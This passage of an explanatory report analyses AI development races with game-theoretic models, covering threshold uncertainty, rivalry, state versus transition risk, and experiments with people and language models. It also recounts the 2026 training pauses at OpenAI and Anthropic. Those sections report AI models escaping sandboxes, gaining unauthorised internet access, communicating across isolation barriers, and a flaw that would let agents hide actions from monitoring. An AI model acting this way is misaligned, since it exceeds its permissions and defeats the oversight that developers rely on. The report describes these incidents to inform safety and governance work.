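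Whether cooperation survives uncertainty depends on how wide the range is. If the range has width *w*, a unit is worth 40/*w* to the country that pays for it, which is more than it costs only if *w* is below 40. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with cooperation succeeding when uncertainty is small and failing when it is large. Their second experiment strongly supported the prediction, and behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line.

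*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that, in experiments, groups almost always met catastrophe when the threshold was uncertain, but still cooperated more than groups that faced no threshold.

### What carries over to AI

The stopping rule has a similar dividing line. If the danger point lies within a range, a developer stops at the bottom of that range, without running any risk, provided the range is no wider than 1 divided by the developer's proportional gain. The maximum width is 5 units for a gain of 0.2 and 2.5 units for a gain of 0.4.

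| Where the danger point may lie | Gain 0.2: stops at | Risk taken | Gain 0.4: stops at | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| 3 to 7 | 3 | 0% | 4.5 | 38% |
| 2 to 8 | 3 | 17% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 50% | 7.5 | 75% |

The danger begins at 5 on average in every row, so the added risk comes only from knowing less about where it begins. Rivalry reduces how much uncertainty developers can tolerate. Research that narrowed the range from 2–8 to 4–6 would eliminate the risk in both columns without making the technology any safer.

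Uncertainty also brings back the prisoner's dilemma, as it does in the climate game. When the danger point could be anywhere from 0 to 10, two rivals whose profits grow by 0.2 together would both prefer to stop at 5, but each gains by advancing until 7.5. When the danger point is known, there is no such stretch between 5 and 7.5, because advancing is safe up to that point and ruinous beyond it.

Climate change and AI development differ in who can cause the disaster. Countries cross a climate threshold through their combined emissions, so a country that expects the others not to cut enough has no reason to make cuts itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the risk depends only on the most advanced developer. A developer that knew the danger point would gain nothing by crossing it, even if it expected its rival to cross. AI developers would therefore need less trust in each other to stay below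 a known danger point than countries need to stay below a known climate threshold. But a single developer can cause a disaster for everyone, however careful the others are.

The experiments may also understate how hard the AI problem is. Players could lose only money. A climate threshold has an agreed scale, such as degrees of warming, but AI developers would first have to agree on how to measure the capability that makes a system dangerous. They also don't know the range in which the danger threshold could lie or the odds within that range, and cooperation in laboratory games suffers most when players lack this information.

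### Waiting in order to learn

If ignorance is so harmful, developers might wait until they know more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when two rival states would wait. Both states in their model know the risk of every version of the technology from the start, so a state that waits learns how to build it more safely but learns nothing new about where the danger lies.

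Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of rising by one level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A state gets 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is the enmity between the two states and is below 1. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

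If two states at level 2 both wait until one reaches level 3, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −*e*/2. A state that tries the weaker version now may end the race, either by winning or by causing a disaster. Waiting is better if *e* times the chance that the attempt ends the race is no more than twice the chance that it causes a disaster.

The table applies the draft's rules to a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. Each attempt with the most advanced version a state knows has an 11 percent chance of disaster, which falls to 1 percent for a version one level lower. An attempt with the weaker technology ends the race 14 percent of the time. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of learning more.

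| Enmity | What the laggard does | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.14 | Waits, as does the leader | 0% |
| 0.14 to 0.79 | Waits unless it catches up | Up to 7% |
| Above 0.79 | Deploys the only version it can build | 41% |

Above 0.79, each of the laggard's attempts has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. The laggard still tries because the leader is already deploying and will probably win before the laggard has learned anything. If the laggard caught up, it could use a version it understood better, and the risk would fall back to about 7 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore associates impatience with hostile rivals and capable laggards. Laggards wait if they are only moderately hostile or have little chance of winning.

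Making AI somewhat safer can also lead states to stop waiting. In another of the draft's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states wait when one is ahead and their most capable versions carry a risk above about 20 percent per attempt. Below about 17 percent, both deploy those versions immediately. Under the draft's rules, lowering the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4 to 17 percent. Further improvements would then make the race safer.

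Complete mastery at level 3 is a generous assumption, because it gives both states something certain to wait for. Stafford and colleagues find largely similar results when the highest level is as risky as the others, and when more than two states compete. Their argument would be harder to make if the states did not know the risks. A state that believed its version had a 2 percent chance of disaster, when the true chance was 11 percent, would have far less reason to wait.

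### Danger from moving and danger from standing still

The effect of a pause depends on whether danger comes from developing new technology or from technology that already exists. Economists call these transition risk and state risk, which correspond to Gan's step hazard and state hazard. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize much of the literature for treating a halt in development as perfectly safe. They argue that if a risky technology already exists, further development can lower the danger by bringing technical solutions sooner and making society rich enough to pay more for safety.

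A hidden danger point creates only transition risk, which does not depend on speed. In the first example, going from 0 to 5 carries a 50 percent risk whether it takes five years or fifty. State risk, by contrast, grows with time. If existing systems create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year until a remedy arrives, the total chance is 18 percent if the remedy takes ten years and 10 percent if it takes five. In an earlier, 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that acceleration can reduce total risk in the same way, by shortening the time spent at each level of technology.

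Speed may itself add danger. A passage from the paper, reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), considers the case in which the hazard of experiments rises faster than their pace. For example, say a remedy is ten units of progress away, existing systems create a state risk of 1 percent a year, and progress adds 1 percent times the square of its speed. At one unit a year, the chance of catastrophe before the remedy arrives is 18 percent. At half or twice that speed, it is 22 percent. A permanent halt makes catastrophe eventually certain, because the remedy never comes. The safest speed is above zero whenever there is any state risk, though it may be far below the speed of a race.

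Fudenberg and Koh assume transition risk in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms face danger only while advancing, and state risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where they face it for as long as they are above the safety threshold. Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as two firms can race, and both are above it by the distance they can cover in six months. If they pause together, the threshold takes a year to reach them. At a hazard of 9 percent a year, the pause carries a risk of nearly 9 percent under state risk and none under transition risk.

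The two papers therefore support a pause for different reasons. A pause protects everyone if the danger comes from advancing capability, even if nobody uses the time for safety research. If the danger comes from the capability firms already have, a pause without safety research only postpones disaster. Withdrawing the most dangerous systems would then help more than a pause, but neither model allows a firm's capability to fall.

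Developers cannot tell the two kinds of danger apart by watching a race that has gone well so far. At a steady speed, a 1 percent risk of disaster for each month of progress and a 1 percent risk for each month of use make a record without disaster equally likely. If the risk comes only from progress, a developer that has crossed no danger point can safely keep using its current system, but if it comes from use (state risk), the developer may have been lucky so far.

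### When developers disagree about the risk

The firms in both papers share one estimate of the hazard, but their decision rules can also be applied to firms that disagree. Suppose one developer places the danger point between 0 and 10, its rival places it between 0 and 20, and each has a steady gain of 0.4 per unit. The worried developer would stop at 7.5 if its rival did too, but the rival plans to go to 17.5. Stopping alone would leave the worried developer exposed to the same danger with lower profits, so it keeps up. Both therefore go to 17.5, the stopping point based on the more optimistic estimate. The risk of ruin is then about 88 percent if the optimist is right and 100 percent if the worried developer is right.

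To the worried developer, such a rival looks like the type in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops, even though the rival is acting rationally on its own estimate of the danger. Evidence about the danger might persuade the rival to pause, but showing that a pause would be matched does not, because the rival expects to gain by racing anyway.

Disagreement does less harm when both estimates are high enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a return to racing sustains pacing only if the hazard is at or above the lower cutoff, which is 5 percent a year in the worked case with a constant hazard. If each firm applies this test to its own estimate, both estimates must be at least 5 percent. Firms with estimates of 6 and 9 percent could pace together, but the threat would not restrain a firm with an estimate of 3 percent.

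A worried developer can also change its rival's payoffs instead of its rival's beliefs. In the opening game, where the critical risk level is 20 percent, suppose A estimates the risk at 40 percent and B estimates it at 10 percent. B then races even if A pauses, so A does better to race too. As before, a sanction on B of more than 0.1 would make a joint pause possible. A payment from A to B of between 0.1 and 0.2, due only if both pause, would also make one possible. If the payment were larger, A would do better to race alone. Both remedies work even if the developers still disagree about the risk, but each developer must be able to see whether the other has paused.

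Two developers may also agree on how large the danger is but not on what kind it is. They might both accept a pause but disagree about when to end it. A developer that believes in state risk would resume once safety research had caught up with existing systems, and would then advance at the pace of that research. A developer that believes in a fixed danger point would consider the next step just as dangerous as before the pause, unless the research had shown where that point lies.

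## How people, language models and AI companies have behaved in races

The game-theoretic models show what developers would do if they understood their game and played it well. Two recent studies examined how people and language models behaved in a simple race. In 2026, two AI companies publicly paused or delayed training of their own models.

### People in a two-company race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific between June 2024 and July 2025, 340 of whom finished. Players were paired, and each ran a company in a race for technological supremacy.

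In every round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes a company one step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes it 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earns more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival plays safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tie. After each round, the players see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

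Only a company that wins or ties risks losing all its points. Its chance of losing them is the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a company that wins after making six unsafe moves in nine rounds has a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

The table gives the expected points for players who make the same move throughout a race of average length, and then the share of people's moves that were unsafe from the second round on.

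| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

At 10 percent risk, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between always safe and always unsafe is a stag hunt. A careful pair would earn more than twice as much as a reckless pair at 60 percent, and more than eight times as much at 90 percent. Yet the share of unsafe choices was only about eight percentage points lower in these two games than at 10 percent.

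Even that small difference is uncertain. The experimenters had planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent games, and they found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent game after seeing how people played. Its higher unsafe share is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for the pairing of players and for their age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans also made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent game, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent game.

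A player's next move was most clearly linked to the rival's last one. After the rival made an unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to 70 percent. Players' attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

This tendency to copy the rival matters for pacing, which can depend on each firm racing if the other does. Many players seem to respond this way without any agreement. But if both players are reckless, copying also keeps them that way, and people who played unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to do so later. The experimenters caution that these links may not be causal, since each move depends on the whole history of the race.

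The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experimenters had not planned this analysis in advance either.

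None of this evidence shows how players behave in a race where a catastrophe would harm all of them. In Tan's argument for racing, a developer that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice between racing and holding back. In the experiment, a player can avoid the danger completely by playing safe. The experiment also doesn't test the case for mutual restraint, because a player's caution protects only that player. Sharing the danger could make people more reckless, since their own care would protect them less, or more careful, since they would have a reason to avoid provoking their rival. The climate experiments did include a shared loss, but they offered no prize for getting ahead.

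### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play this game, each against a copy of itself. Several are small versions made for speed and low cost, such as GPT-5 nano, so the seven do not represent the most capable systems. The table gives the unsafe share for five of them.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
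|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models made fewer unsafe moves as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no consistent response to risk. Claude Opus 5 came closest to having a critical risk level, making almost only unsafe moves when the risk was low and almost none when it was high. About a third of its moves were unsafe overall, which suggests that it also played safe at 60 percent risk, as a player should if it expects its rival to play safe.

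Pham and colleagues compare these results with a model of evolving strategies, in which players tend to copy whatever earned others the most. At its main settings, the model predicts unsafe shares of 99 percent at low risk, 98 percent at medium risk and 2 percent at high risk. People's behaviour changed much less sharply with risk. To fit it, the original experimenters had to assume that players choose largely at random and respond only weakly to differences in earnings.

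Players with similar averages can play differently. GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to the human one, but more than half of its games fitted none of the eleven common patterns of play that Pham and colleagues identified. People's games included all eleven patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's games followed one of three. In a statistical model that predicts each player's next move, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 percent for GPT-5 nano. A player that ignores its rival's moves would not carry out a threat to return to racing.

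It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. In another test, they renamed the moves P and Q. Changing the story around the game then affected play when P meant safe but not when Q did, although the rules were the same.

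A short description of the company's executive had a much larger effect. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised the unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The figures in the table therefore reflect both the model and the particular prompt, and are poor evidence of any settled preference for safety or speed.

### Races with three to five companies

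The same study includes 180 larger races between copies of GPT-5 nano and copies of GPT-5.4 nano. Play did not become steadily more reckless as the number of companies increased.

| Companies | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Payoffs change with the number of companies, so these results do not isolate the effect of having more rivals. The companies share 4 points in each round in proportion to their speed, and a company loses 1 point when it plays safe. If everyone plays safe, each earns 1 point a round with two companies, about 0.33 with three and −0.2 with five. If five companies all play unsafe, each earns 0.8. A company in a larger race therefore has less to gain from joint caution, even if it trusts its rivals completely. The danger still falls only on winners, so these races do not test the earlier finding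 that a joint pause requires more trust in each rival when there are more of them.

When given no description of its executive, GPT-5 nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the executive was described as risk-seeking, it played unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that selection explains this reversal, because unsafe moves are faster and the companies that make them most often tend to end up in front. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 nano.

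### What company leaders and employees say they want

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei's answer, which Fudenberg and Koh quote as "I would prefer that," leaves open whether Anthropic would still race once its rivals had paused, so it fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt. Hassabis came closer to settling that point, though he could advocate a pause and still not pause himself.

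In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated AI research could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they do not ask any company to slow down.

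One copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Fudenberg and Koh's proof of a joint stop requires something close to that. Rivals can learn from a public list of names that their counterparts are worried, but not what those companies would do, because most of the signatories do not decide when their employer trains a model.

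Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost immediately, and Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support. President Trump was sceptical. Direct rivals were publicly discussing slowing down together, which many people who argue for racing consider unrealistic. However, a company can agree that the industry should slow down and still race until it does.

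### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026, both times after a failure of its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also moved resources into safety work. Training had restarted by September, when OpenAI paused it again after a second incident.

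In the September incident, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. The pause therefore began around 20 September, about a week after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay. OpenAI attributes the pause to the incident, although the dates alone might suggest a first step towards a joint slowdown.

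The company's actions during the pause support that explanation. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company moved its training and tests into an offline environment and had its strongest models try to break out. According to The Tribune, these models escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and then restarted, without requiring any rival to act first.

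A repair pause like this ends when the company has fixed its safeguards, whatever its competitors are doing. A company could instead pause to see whether its rivals stop too, and resume early if they do not. Only that kind of pause would show that the company was above its critical risk level and trusted its rivals to respond.

A developer may have reason to pause for repairs even if it is sure its rival will race. In the opening game at a 10 percent risk, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. If a lead is worth as much as in Gan's contest, where a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, a six-week delay lowers a developer's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to about 47 percent. An 11-day delay lowers it by less. If losing to a safe winner is worth 0.3, as in the opening game, and the rival's risk stays at 10 percent, the six-week delay is worthwhile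 when it cuts the developer's own risk from 10 percent to below about 6.5 percent. If losing were worth nothing, the delay would have to cut that risk to below about 5 percent.

OpenAI's pauses therefore count against the cruder claim that competition prevents any developer from halting even briefly, but they do not refute the case for racing. Tan predicted that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself. These incidents did stop one company's training, but the second stop lasted less than two weeks, and the company then resumed training frontier models.

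Outsiders have limited ways to check what such a pause achieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

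### Anthropic's delay

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next model required a higher safety standard than the company had reached.

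Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This is closer to pacing than OpenAI's pauses were, because Anthropic held back before anything had gone wrong and used the time for safety work to catch up. But it was also a repair pause, as Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and he did not make the extension depend on OpenAI or Google.

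In the pacing model, a leader slows down alone if the danger is high enough, or if it expects its follower to slow down once it has caught up. Anthropic's delay is consistent with either explanation, but it is short enough that neither may apply. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time. Outsiders may not see a company's internal progress for months, so a rival cannot tell from the announcement how much Anthropic has slowed. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a gap between internal and public capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain.

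The delay did not visibly hurt the company either. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese edition of the same article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because other good news came that day, including a broker's favourable rating. The article also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, who argues that slowing down suits the laboratories because each stronger model costs far more than the last. If he is right, a company could hold back to protect its profits, and its restraint would be weak evidence of how it judges the danger.

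### From a voluntary delay to a legal limit

Neither company presented its pause as a response to a threat from a rival. The only penalties under discussion were legal ones. Amodei wrote in November that legislation was the only way to ensure that companies complied widely, and he proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before its release.
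- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from building ever stronger successors without people.
- The law would deliberately limit the pace of the most powerful models.

For the last of these, Amodei considers capping the computing power that companies use to improve AI, but prefers to ban them from training or deploying models above a given level of capability without matching safeguards. This comes close to a safety threshold enforced by law. He also suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one.

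Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's opening optimism. He thinks Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and he calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. The objection also applies to the delay, because a few weeks of repairs can reduce danger that comes mainly from careless work but will not be enough if nobody yet knows how to control much stronger systems.

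Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed a limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safety methods improved. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it could reliably protect against that level's risks, starting with people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing. They also said they would rather give up superintelligence than build it and lose human control. UA.News mentions no matching delay at OpenAI.

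Both plans would tie capability to safety, but they differ on enforcement. Amodei wants a regulator with the power to block releases. OpenAI did not say what role government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, although its researchers worry that without common rules, careful companies will lose to reckless ones. In the opening game, a limit without penalties can hold only if the risk is above the critical level and the companies trust each other to respect the limit.

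Rivals would also have to measure capability. OpenAI suggests tracking it with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has promised to publish its results regularly. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Rivals that cannot compare their models will struggle to notice when one exceeds the limit.

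Competition law is another obstacle, and the game-theoretic models omit it. If competitors simply agreed to slow down, authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A company that would prefer a mutual pause may therefore have to pause alone, so the lack of an explicit agreement is weak evidence that companies do not want one.

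The same public statements may serve commercial ends. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation, because companies usually win such rules slowly and in private, whereas AI regulation is debated publicly. Critics of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes one, and his company sells the chips that developers need for new models.

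Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. An extension beyond January would be more informative than the first six weeks, because it would cost more. According to Yahoo Finance, cited by UA.News, the effects of a longer delay could appear in the second half of 2027.
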